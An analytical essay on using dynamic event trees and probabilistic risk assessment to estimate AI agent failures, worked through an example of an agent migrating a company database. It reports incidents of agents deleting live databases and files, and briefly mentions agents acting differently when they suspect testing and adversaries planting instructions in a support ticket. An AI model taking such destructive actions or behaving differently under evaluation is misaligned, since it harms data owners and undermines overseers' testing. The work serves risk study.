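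The Halden study is a serious test, but it is small compared with the record of the plant codes. Fourteen crews ran its main scenarios, which involved a ruptured steam generator tube. If each crew had a 1% chance of making some disastrous mistake, the probability that none of the fourteen would make it is $0.99^{14}$, or about 87%. The data can therefore show whether a crew model gets the usual course of events right, such as how long crews take to isolate the damaged steam generator, but they provide very little evidence about the rare errors that a risk assessment needs to cover.

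Crew models also have no equivalent of the conservation laws beneath a plant code's correlations. Conservation of energy limits how wrong a calculated temperature can be, even when the heat transfer correlation is wrong. Simulator data on crews have a scaling problem too, because crews in a research simulator expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will be hurt. In the station blackout benchmark described earlier, many integral tests support RELAP5-3D's calculation of when the water nears the top of the fuel, but nothing comparable to LOFT supports the jump in the crew's stress multiplier at that point.

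### Credibility by use

Reviewers judge a code for one use at a time, so the range of its tests limits how confident they can be. MELCOR's developers, for example, are extending it to reactors not cooled by water. Sandia's page lists three tests on sodium fires as completed, but lists the comparisons for molten-salt reactors, sodium-cooled reactor accidents and gas-cooled reactors as planned. Anyone who relied on that list to justify using MELCOR for a molten-salt reactor would have the same conservation laws as for a water-cooled plant but almost none of the same evidence.

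A single simulation can also leave the validated range partway through. In a station blackout, the code uses well-tested physics to calculate when the water falls to the top of the fuel. Calculating hydrogen a few hours later requires an assumption about the shape of rubble, and if the crew intervenes in between, everything afterwards also depends on a crew model. The program reports all these results to the same number of digits, regardless of their reliability. A core damage frequency needs only the early part, so it can be fairly credible even when the same tree's estimate of how much radioactive material escapes is not.

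## What a simulator of AI failures would have to compute

A simulator of AI failures would have to compute how an AI system and its surroundings change over time, as a plant code does for a reactor. The clearest case is an agent, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a goal. An agent built on a large language model plans a step, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and plans again.

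Suppose a company lets such an agent maintain its customer database. The agent applies a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, such as by moving addresses into their own table. The script has a fault and deletes records it should have moved. A monitoring program may raise an alert, and an engineer who sees it may halt the agent and restore the data from a backup. The company overwrites its backups on a fixed schedule, so after a certain time no intact copy remains and the loss is permanent.

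In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reported one such accident, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### State, transition rule and end states

*Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis* (Acosta and Siu, 1993) provides a template for specifying a simulator of AI failures. Acosta and Siu studied a ruptured steam generator tube. They define a dynamic event tree by five choices: the variables that distinguish branches, the full set of variables that describe the system, the rules for branching, the rules for stopping or merging branches, and the tools that calculate everything else. In their view, the state of a plant accident has to include the hardware, process variables such as pressure, the condition of the operators, the history of the scenario and the time. They also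 record what the crew thinks has gone wrong separately from what it plans to do, so that the simulated crew can take the right steps even when its diagnosis is wrong.

An AI failure needs a similar inventory.

| Part of the state | What the simulator tracks | In the migration example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Model version, the text it is working from (its context), tools and permissions | The agent can write to the live database |
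| Software and data | Contents and settings of every system the agent can change | Tables, backups and the overwriting schedule |
| Users | Their requests, replies and knowledge | A colleague who wants the migration done today |
| Adversaries | Their goals, access and attempts so far | Someone who plants false instructions in a support ticket |
| Monitors | What they measure, their thresholds and delays | An alert on unusual numbers of deletions |
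| Human responders | What they are doing and what they believe is wrong | The engineer on call |
| Clock | Time since the initiating event | Hours until the last intact backup disappears |

The simulator also needs a transition rule, which determines how one state leads to the next. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on predicting an agent's safety violations while it runs, treats the agent and its environment together as a system that moves at random from state to state. An action $a_i$ in state $v_{i-1}$ leads to a new state $v_i$, and a run is a chain of such steps. It helps to write the agent's part and the environment's part separately:

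$$a_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_i),\qquad v_i\sim P(\cdot\mid v_{i-1},a_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action it might take next. $P$ gives the probabilities of the states that could follow.

The simulator has to jump to whichever event comes next, whatever causes it. The alert can fire, the engineer can wake up and a backup can expire while the agent sits idle, and a simulator that advanced only when the agent acted would miss these parts of the accident.

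The migration can end with the data intact or fully restored, with a partial loss, or with a permanent loss of everything the script deleted. A run can also reach its time limit while the data are missing but a backup still exists. That outcome needs its own end state, because counting it as a loss would repeat the practice Siu criticised in stalled plant simulations.

### Branching rules for the migration

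The tree splits, or a run ends, at these points:

1. The agent submits a migration to the live database. The script is either faulty or sound.
2. A faulty script reaches the database. The database runs it or refuses it, for example because the agent lacks permission.
3. The number of deleted records passes the monitor's threshold. The alert fires or fails to fire.
4. A set time has passed since the alert. The engineer has noticed it or has not, and the rule applies again at later times.
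5. The engineer looks into the alert. She halts the agent, or she takes the alert for a false alarm.
6. The agent has stopped. The restoration succeeds completely, succeeds partly or fails.
7. The last intact backup expires. If nobody has restored the data by then, the run ends in permanent loss.

The list leaves out the possibility that a customer phones about a missing order, so a tree built from it would somewhat overstate the risk. The omissions that worried Siu make the risk look lower than it is.

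Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased months of work. Such deletions can be fast. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reports that the agent took 9 seconds, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. No engineer can read an alert and halt an agent in nine seconds, so halting it prevents only further damage, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the backups. A simulator that calculated the deletion perfectly but had the wrong backup settings would still get the end state wrong.

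### What an analyst can run and what has to be simulated

Engineers calculate how a reactor core would melt because they can't melt one whenever they want to see what happens. An analyst can, however, run an AI system. The same model with the same tools can attempt the migration thousands of times in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that touches no live systems. The analyst doesn't need a model of $\pi$, because the AI system itself supplies the actions, but does need to simulate $P$, the surroundings.

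The analyst can run the AI agent itself in the simulation, whereas in nuclear PRA the decision-makers were the weakest part. The Halden study had fourteen crews, but an agent can be tested on thousands of migrations. If it completes 3,000 without a fault, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that its fault rate is below 0.1%, since $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. The analyst can also load a copy of the real database into the same software version, and start each new branch from a saved copy of the data and the agent's context. The people and any adversaries are much harder to copy.

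However, the 0.1% applies only to migrations like those in the test. An agent acts on what it observes, so its behaviour can change if a detail of the test environment is wrong, or if it recognises or suspects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The advantage over reactors remains, but an analyst needs a good copy of the agent's working environment to study the agent thoroughly.

### Where the simulated setting differs from the real one

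Robotics researchers know this problem well, because robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their methods to agents built on large AI models. They use a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step decisions. In each state the agent takes an action, a transition rule gives the next state, and a reward scores the result. They define the gap for an agent with policy $\pi$ as

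$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure of performance in simulation and in reality. If that measure is the probability of permanent data loss, $G$ is the error in the simulated probability. Liu and colleagues trace the gap to differences in observation, action, transition and reward.

Observations differ when the real agent reads something that the simulated one never met, such as typing errors or a different language. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents given instructions in Chinese often chose the right English-language tool but put Chinese words into fields that required English. The error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model from 2025, and from 13.5% to 28.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A simulator with only English-speaking users would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for Chinese-speaking users. In the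 migration example, the corresponding danger is a live database that looks like a test database, as in the case Antipov reported.

The available actions can differ too. Test environments tend to offer a few clearly distinct tools, while real ones contain many that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoys with the same name as the correct tool but an empty or incorrect description. For a risk estimate, leaving out harmful actions may be a worse problem. If the sandbox contains no password for the live database, the agent cannot take the most harmful action, and the simulated risk will be too low.

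Transitions differ when the environment responds to an action in a way the simulator does not reproduce. Liu and colleagues mention tools that time out or return incomplete data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* apparently describes the same accident as Fadilpašić's report. A junction is a directory entry that leads to a folder stored elsewhere. A simulator that treated it as an ordinary folder could have recorded the deletion as a harmless clean-up.

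Reward fits least well, because a working agent usually receives no reward signal. Liu and colleagues use the term for the time, money and other resources that tests ignore. The nearest counterpart in a risk assessment is the check that classifies the end state. A check that looks only for the new address table would pass a migration that had deleted half the customer records. The boundaries between the four parts are also partly a matter of convention. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, puts noisy tool descriptions under observation but misleading ones under reward.

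The usual remedy in robotics is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions during training so widely that reality probably falls within their range. *AgentRobustBench* applies this to agents. Domain randomisation may make an agent safer, but it does not make the simulator more accurate, and calculating a risk figure also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in real use.

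### Can a dynamic event tree give AI risk figures?

These difficulties suggest an argument against using dynamic event trees for AI at present:

1. The risk figures from a dynamic event tree depend on its simulator.
2. AI systems work in open-ended settings, which have no conservation laws or scaling rules to carry test results over to real use.
3. The worst outcomes have never happened, so nobody can check a simulator against measurements of them.
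4. Developers replace AI models within months, faster than anyone could validate a simulator for them.
5. Therefore dynamic event trees cannot yet give AI risk figures.

Some branches depend on the simulator much more than others. In the migration example, the counterpart of core uncovery is the expiry of the last intact backup, and the company can read from its settings when that will happen. An analyst would have much more trouble estimating how soon an engineer notices an alert at night. Some decisions also do not need an accurate estimate of total damage. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the countermeasures in the same order. Agreement between models does not prove that the ranking is right, though, since several BEMUSE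 teams made the same error about the accumulators.

Jackson and colleagues support the claim about open-ended settings. They write that engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails in nuclear power and aerospace, but not for general-purpose AI. Software itself follows exact rules. A copy of a database deletes the same records as the original when given the same command, so simulating it requires no fitted formula or scale model. In this respect a database migration is easier to simulate than boiling water. But no law limits what a user will request or what an adversary will try, and no established rule converts the failure rate in a small test company into the rate in a large one. Even conservation laws don't guarantee an accurate simulation, since MAAP5 and MELCOR both obey them and still disagree about Fukushima. The premise is therefore strong for an agent with free use of the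 internet and much weaker for one that can only run scripts on a single database.

The lack of measurements is most serious for catastrophes. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues find no comparable records for catastrophic AI risks, and near misses are poorly documented. For ordinary accidents, a company can test the parts separately, as nuclear engineers did. It can deliberately delete records in a copy of the system to see how often the alert fires, or time a practice restoration. It also has real accidents to compare with. The news reports from 2026 are evidence that a sequence can occur and of how fast it runs, but not of how often it happens, because they do not give the number of migrations that agents completed safely. It is a separate question whether tests of the parts can justify trust in the whole.

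The rapid replacement of models is a limited problem because nobody has to simulate the model. An analyst can run each new one in the same copy of the database, with the same alert and backups. Jackson and colleagues' participants thought that the release of a significantly more capable model would plausibly be a reason to update a risk estimate, and here the update could be quick. However, $G$ depends on $\pi$. Switching to Chinese multiplied Qwen3-Next's error rate by more than eight and GPT-5's by about two, so a simulator that omits a condition can be nearly right for one model and badly wrong for another. A more capable agent may also use a tool that its predecessors ignored and leave the range in which the simulator was validated. The analyst would have to compare the two agents' actions and check the simulator again wherever the new agent does something the old one did not.

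So the argument is convincing for catastrophes in open-ended settings, but not for a bounded accident such as the migration. There, a dynamic event tree can give an estimate based on measurements for most of the software branches and on stated assumptions for the human branches.

### Likelihood bands instead of a simulator

Analysts who want to assess broader risks have to work without a simulator. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a method, called PRA for AI, and a workbook that was in early user testing when the paper was written. Assessors go through a list of the AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each item they write scenarios that lead step by step from an initiating event to harm.

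They then divide each scenario's likelihood into conditional steps. One simplified example is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

The assessors judge each step from whatever evidence they have. If testers bypassed a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessors consider how closely the test resembled the scenario and record the 30% as partial evidence. They place the whole scenario in one of nine bands for its likelihood over a period such as one or five years. Most bands span a factor of ten. Six severity levels run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. A scenario with at least 700 deaths and a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 gets a 4. When assessors' estimates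 differ greatly, they compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

Wisakanto and colleagues allow an assessor to trace how harm spreads through society with a validated model, including one that simulates many interacting people or organisations. They expect structured expert judgement to be more common at that stage because such effects are so remote from the AI system.

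The wide bands avoid a precision that nobody could defend, but they do not remove the uncertainty in the steps. If assessors know each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which is three bands wide. The final choice of band then depends heavily on judgement, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not reproduce the same result. A core damage frequency is a sum over scenarios, but the summary reports only the highest risk level among them, so a hundred scenarios at level 4 look no worse than one.

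The method also does not model time, so in the migration example, whether the engineer acts before the backup expires would be reduced to a single judged probability. Losing most company databases would not reach the lowest severity level, since the method is meant for harm to society.

Jackson and colleagues consider the lack of a time dimension a general weakness of AI risk models. Most current models, they write, describe one likely attack on one assumed defence, although a real attack can last for days or weeks while both sides adapt. Modellers could add time steps and defenders who respond, but every addition brings more quantities to estimate, and the number of possible correlations between them grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. Most risk models assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an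 AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

They mention two alternatives: keeping the models static but revising them often, or agent-based modelling, which simulates many actors who each follow their own rules. Agent-based modelling comes closest to the simulator that a dynamic event tree needs, but they raise it only as a possibility. Workshop participants feared that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks, and doubted that detailed models are worthwhile when the data are so poor. These doubts apply to agent-based modelling too. A simulated cyberattack would need rules for how each attacker and defender behaves, and for now those rules would come largely from the kind of expert judgement that the PRA for AI workbook already collects.

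## How simulator error changes a risk estimate

Whether the migration ends in permanent loss depends largely on whether an engineer notices the deletion before the company's scheduled backups overwrite the last intact copy. In Siu's terms, the loss becomes permanent when the time required exceeds the time available.

The numbers in this example are invented. A faulty script runs on the live database and an alert fires at once. Restoring the data always works if the engineer notices the alert in time. The time she takes to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so her chance of noticing in the next minute is the same however long she has already missed the alert. The simulator supplies $t$, the number of minutes from the alert until the loss becomes irreversible. The chance that she notices too late is $e^{-t/10}$.

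### A deadline wrong by half an hour

Suppose the simulator predicts that the last backup disappears after 60 minutes. The probability of permanent loss is then $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. If the last backup really disappears after 30 minutes, the probability is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, about twenty times higher. Such a mistake is easy to make. The company may have set its backups to last an hour, while a clean-up job that nobody modelled deletes old copies whenever the disk fills up. The script's own log files could fill the disk.

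Overestimating the deadline by $\Delta$ minutes makes the risk look too small by a factor of $e^{\Delta/10}$, so each extra ten minutes shrinks the estimate by a factor of 2.7. An error in the engineer's average delay has a similar effect. If she takes 20 minutes on average instead of 10 and the deadline really is 60, the probability is again 0.05, about twenty times the estimate. Researchers who checked forecasts made by replaying past conversations measured one error of about this size, 21-fold.

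Running the simulation more often does not help. With a million runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0025\times0.9975}{10^6}}\approx0.00005$$

or 2% of the estimate. The analyst would report a 95% interval of about 0.0024 to 0.0026, and the true value would lie almost a thousand standard errors above it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ simulated samples. By that rule, 40,000 runs would have been enough here, and the other 960,000 only reduce the scatter around the wrong value. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the same point about simulated driving: repetition can reduce sampling uncertainty, but systematic modelling errors remain.

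Many low-fidelity runs can even be less informative than a few high-fidelity ones. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity driving simulator. The low-fidelity simulator ran the most tests and found the fewest failures. A method that combined the two found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer's delay does not depend on the deadline. Siu advises reviewers to question this whenever an analysis counts an accident's slow development as reducing the risk, because a slow change may not prompt anyone to act. A script that deletes a few records a minute leaves more time to save the rest, but it may stay below the alert's threshold. If the delay and the deadline are dependent, the analyst needs their joint distribution, and a simulator that gets each distribution right separately can still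 get the risk wrong.

### Other ways for error to enter

Simulator error can affect a risk estimate in six ways, one of which is wrong timing. The table gives an invented example of each. It has no corrected value for the crashed runs because nobody knows how they would have ended.

| Error | What happens in the migration | Estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong timing | The last backup disappears after 30 minutes, not 60 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
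| Wrong order | In 2% of cases the backup job overwrites the last intact copy before the alert fires | 0.0025 | 0.022 |
| Missing branch | In 1% of cases the migration also disables the alert | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Misclassified end state | The final check misses a fifth of the losses and reports 0.5% of harmless runs as losses | 0.0070 | 0.0025 |
| Inputs outside the validated range | Analysts timed engineers in office hours, but a tenth of migrations run at night, when the mean delay is 30 minutes | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
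| Crashed runs | 1% of simulated runs hang | 0.0125 if they count as losses, 0.0025 if the analyst drops them | unknown |

A timing error changes the probability gradually until it is large enough to reverse the order of two events. The tree then has the wrong branches. If the backup job runs before the alert, the engineer has nothing left to save, so the tree should not branch on her response. MAAP5 and MELCOR differ on whether steam gets hot enough to burst a pipe before the reactor vessel fails, so at least one of them produces the wrong branches.

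The missing branch raises the probability to $0.01+0.99\times0.0025\approx0.0125$, five times the estimate, assuming that nobody notices the deletion in time without the alert. It also puts a floor of 0.01 under the real risk, which is missing from the simulation. If the company keeps its backups for two hours, the simulated risk falls to $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006, while the real risk stays just above 0.01, about 1,600 times higher. The lower the simulated risk, the larger the factor by which it understates the real one.

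Siu gives a real case of such an omission. Planners used a traffic simulation to judge whether an emergency plan for the area around a nuclear plant was acceptable. The simulation allowed for slower driving in bad weather but not for traffic accidents or for drivers who ignored directions and drove against the flow of traffic.

Because failures are rare, misclassifying the end states of even a small fraction of harmless runs as losses can greatly inflate the risk estimate. In the table's example, the check reports four-fifths of the real losses, which contributes 0.002 to the estimate. It also reports a loss in one of every 200 harmless runs, which adds 0.005. About 70% of the reported losses are therefore false alarms.

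Error can also make a risk estimate too low. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's planned movement. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and wrongly fails to intervene twice. A cruder log would record four failures but not their type, so an assessor could not tell how many times the car had braked needlessly and how many times it had failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if the engineer halts the agent early, someone must reconstruct what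 it would have done before classifying the run as a prevented loss.

In the row on the validated range, the tenth of migrations that run at night accounts for 86% of the risk. The simulator would give no sign of this, because it processes a night-time migration like any other. Siu suggests that reviewers ask whether a program checks for inputs outside the range where its parts apply. He also warns against sampling inputs separately when they depend on each other. In a reactor model, the heat transfer coefficient and the friction factor depend on the same fluid properties, so independent draws can produce physically impossible combinations. An analyst who independently draws a database's size and the time needed to copy it makes the same mistake.

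How the analyst counts runs that crash or hang can affect the risk estimate more than errors in the simulated physics. If a fraction $h$ of runs don't finish and the rest end in loss with probability $p$, the overall probability of loss lies between $(1-h)p$ and $(1-h)p+h$. Dropping the unfinished runs assumes that they would have ended in loss as often as the others. This is doubtful, because simulators tend to hang in unusual conditions, where accidents may also be more common. The analyst can at least report both ends of the range.

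### Errors that build up over many steps

The example so far has one deadline, but an agent may take a hundred steps, and the simulator has to predict how the environment responds to each. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, have studied how errors in these predictions accumulate.

They measure the error of one step by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the simulator gives a command a 3% chance of timing out, the real chance is 5%, and the two agree about everything else that matters, the distance is 0.02. Suppose the simulator's prediction is within a distance $e$ of the truth in every state and after every action. Its error about a whole run then has a limit, which follows in four steps:

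1. Imagine a simulated run and a real one side by side, with the same agent in the same starting state. Because the two predictions overlap by at least $1-e$, one can pair their outcomes so that both runs move to the same next state with at least that probability.
2. As long as the runs agree, the same argument applies to the next step. They therefore still agree after $T$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-e)^T$.
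3. If they have agreed throughout, an event such as permanent data loss has happened in both or in neither. The event's probability in the simulator and in reality can differ by no more than the chance that the runs have parted.
4. The chance that the runs part at one of $T$ steps cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most $Te$.

In symbols, for any event $E$ in the run,

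$$|P_{\text{sim}}(E)-P_{\text{real}}(E)|\le1-(1-e)^T\le Te$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the tighter middle expression by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap after each step. They show that the usual linear argument includes more error than is possible. With $e=0.01$ and $T=100$, $Te$ is 1, which rules nothing out, while the middle expression gives 0.63.

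Neither version helps much with rare events. If an event has an estimated probability of 0.0001 in a run of 100 steps and $e$ is 0.000001, the bound is also 0.0001, so the true probability could be anything from zero to double the estimate. Reducing the bound to 10% of the estimate would require an $e$ of 0.0000001. Even an $e$ of 0.000001 is almost impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that a response the simulator never produces has a real probability below one in a million, an analyst would need to observe a single state about three million times without seeing that response.

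The bound describes the worst case, and Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example that reaches it. In one version of the world, the system always stays in the good state, and in the other it moves to the bad state with probability $e$ at each step and never returns. Errors do this much damage only if they all favour the same outcome and are never undone. Most simulator errors are less harmful. For example, a slightly different log message counts fully towards $e$ but rarely affects whether the data survive. The bound also uses the largest error in any state, including states the agent hardly ever reaches. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that averages the one-step error over the states the agent visits. The error still grows in proportion to the length of the run, and Jiang notes that the total variation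 distance is hard to estimate directly.

But accidents can come close to the worst case, because permanent data loss can't be undone and a simulator that omits a harmful response omits it at every step. The bound is therefore more pessimistic for estimates of how long a task will take than for estimates of whether the agent will destroy something.

Relative errors compound less severely. If the simulator's probability for every possible transition is within 1% of the true value, its probability for any event over 100 steps is correct to within a factor of about 2.7, however rare the event. But estimating a rare transition's probability to within 1% takes about 10,000 observed occurrences of it. A simulator with a missing branch does not meet the 1% condition, because it gives that branch a probability of zero.

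### Sampling error and model discrepancy

An analyst can reduce sampling error by running the simulator again, but the rest of the error needs a different treatment. Statisticians who fit simulators to measurements often start with a plain error model, which Chkrebtii (2018), in *Bayesian inference for computer experiments*, writes as

$$y_i=m(x_i,\theta)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a measurement under conditions $x_i$, $m$ is the simulator, $\theta$ its adjustable settings, and $\varepsilon_i$ random noise. The statistical model assumes that the simulator is exactly right for some value of $\theta$. The slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) point out that calibrating a wrong simulator gives wrong settings, and that more data only makes the analyst surer of them.

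Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, therefore added a term for what remains wrong at even the best-fitting settings:

$$y_i=m(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

The term $\delta(x)$ is the model discrepancy. They treated it as a Gaussian process with mean zero, in effect a random curve that takes similar values under similar conditions. Measurements at one set of conditions then correct the simulator's predictions nearby. Far from any measurement, the correction fades to zero and the method only widens the uncertainty range. An analyst can then see that a prediction is far from the data, but not how the simulator is wrong there.

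The wider range still changes the risk. Suppose that the simulator's deadline of 60 minutes is correct on average, but that its discrepancy has a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The average probability of loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-(60+\delta)/10}\right]=e^{-6+15^2/(2\times10^2)}\approx0.0076$$

This is three times the original estimate, even though the simulator is as likely to predict the deadline too early as too late. A deadline that comes 15 minutes earlier than predicted adds much more risk than one that comes 15 minutes later removes.

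The 15 minutes is hard to justify, a difficulty reactor analysts know well. A plant model can have about 100,000 input values, of which analysts typically vary a few tens, according to Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011), in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*. Varying them shows how sensitive the code is, which is why Lewis refused to call the result uncertainty. In *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty*, Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh (2013) first spread the known uncertainties in inputs and sub-models through the code. They then add a second stage, adjusting the resulting distribution with data from integral tests to allow for user choices, numerical approximations and sources of uncertainty nobody had listed. They concede that where the data come from scaled-down facilities, any figure for model uncertainty rests mainly on expert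 judgement. A company could obtain comparable data for the migration by rehearsing the accident on a copy of its systems and recording when the last backup disappears.

### Thirty thousand runs without a failure

Testers often see no failures at all. As in the earlier example of 3,000 clean migrations, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent runs can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability $p$ is below about $3/n$. If $p$ were $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures, $(1-p)^n$, would be only about 5%. For 30,000 runs, the limit is 0.0001.

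The same arithmetic applies to nuclear plant software. The assessment of the computerised protection system at Britain's Sizewell B plant used a target of 0.0001 failures per demand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests for 99% confidence that the target is met. The formula gives about 46,000.

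The rule needs tests that match the system's operational profile, which is software engineers' term for the mix of situations it meets in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers did their work correctly, and either could have found this figure by weighting the results by that ratio.

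The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of a company's migrations involve very old databases, and that the agent destroys data in 5% of those and in no others. The overall probability is 0.0005, five times the supposed upper limit. A representative test of 30,000 runs would produce about 15 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about three in ten million. A test that leaves out the old databases would produce no failures, but its 30,000 clean runs would be evidence only about newer databases. Weighting cannot correct this unless someone thought to include old databases in the test.

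The runs must also be independent. If a tester repeats 300 migrations 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the database, the test provides only about 300 independent observations. The upper limit is then 1%, a hundred times higher than if all 30,000 runs were independent.

Testers can also undermine the rule by fixing a fault after a failure and restarting the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that when testers deliberately search for failures, finding one shows only that it is possible, and finding none does not put a limit on how often failures occur.

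Even a perfectly run simulator test puts an upper limit only on the simulated failure probability. The real probability could exceed 0.0001 by the full simulation gap, and the size of that gap can't be determined from any number of failure-free runs.

### Detail and false precision

Building a more detailed simulator may not reduce these errors. Siu advises reviewers to "be wary of assuming that detail ensures accuracy", partly because each additional sub-model brings its own inputs. Analysts give poorly known inputs wide ranges, some of which extend beyond the conditions in which the sub-model works. If each input has a 2% chance of falling outside its valid range, about 10% of runs with five such inputs contain at least one invalid input, compared with 64% of runs with fifty.

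Adding detail to a model can also add assumptions that nobody notices. Suppose an analyst replaces the engineer's single delay with five stages: the message arrives, she sees it, she opens her laptop, she finds the database, and she recognises the problem. Each stage takes two minutes on average, and the analyst treats them as independent. The average total is still ten minutes, and the model looks more realistic. But the probability that she needs more than an hour falls from 0.0025 to about 0.000000004, because several stages would have to be extremely slow at once. The accident now looks almost 700,000 times less likely, although the analyst has measured nothing new. In reality, one cause, such as a phone left in another room, can delay everything.

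A program can report a risk estimate to many digits regardless of how accurate the simulator is. Siu lists an unwarranted "aura of high precision" among the problems that developers of dynamic PRA still have to solve, and notes that animated simulations of floods can strengthen the impression.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to correct for this. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $s$ be the chance that it is sound, $p_1$ the calculated probability of the accident, and $p_2$ the probability of the accident if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then

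$$p=s\,p_1+(1-s)\,p_2$$

"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The paper describes a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw as, if anything, optimistic, because a statistical model of retractions suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

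Doubt about an extremely low risk estimate pushes the figure up, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated.

In the migration example, the correction matters most when the simulator's estimate is very small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator is seriously wrong, and that in this case the probability of loss is 0.05. The estimate for a one-hour deadline rises from 0.0025 to 0.0030, which would hardly affect a decision. The estimate for a two-hour deadline rises from 0.000006 to about 0.0005, more than eighty times as high. The 1% and the 0.05 are guesses, but almost any plausible guesses would add far more than the original two-hour estimate. A second simulator can reduce the doubt if its errors are independent of the first one's, but two simulators that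 read the deadline from the same backup settings would both miss the clean-up job.

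## Running the AI system in a sandbox

In a sandbox, the real AI system acts, real software carries out its commands, and the analyst records what happens. Researchers call one complete run, from the start of the task to the end state, a rollout. The main attraction for risk assessment is that nobody has to predict details such as the backup deadline. A sandbox that runs the company's own backup software, with the same clean-up job and an equally full disk, would lose its old copies as early as the real system does.

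### Growing a tree from rollouts

Repeating the whole migration is a slow way to study a rare loss, because most rollouts end well. A dynamic event tree spends more of the effort on rollouts that have begun to go wrong. It could work like this:

1. The analyst copies the database, the backup job and the alert into a sandbox and gives the agent its task.
2. A control program watches the sandbox and pauses the rollout when a branching rule fires, for instance when the agent is about to submit its script.
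3. The program saves a snapshot of the disk, the running processes, the clock and the agent's context. The AI model itself needs no snapshot, since all it carries from one step to the next is its context and the files it has written.
4. The program creates branches from the snapshot. It can ask the agent for its next action many times over and start a branch from each different answer, or it can inject a fault, such as an alert that fails to fire.
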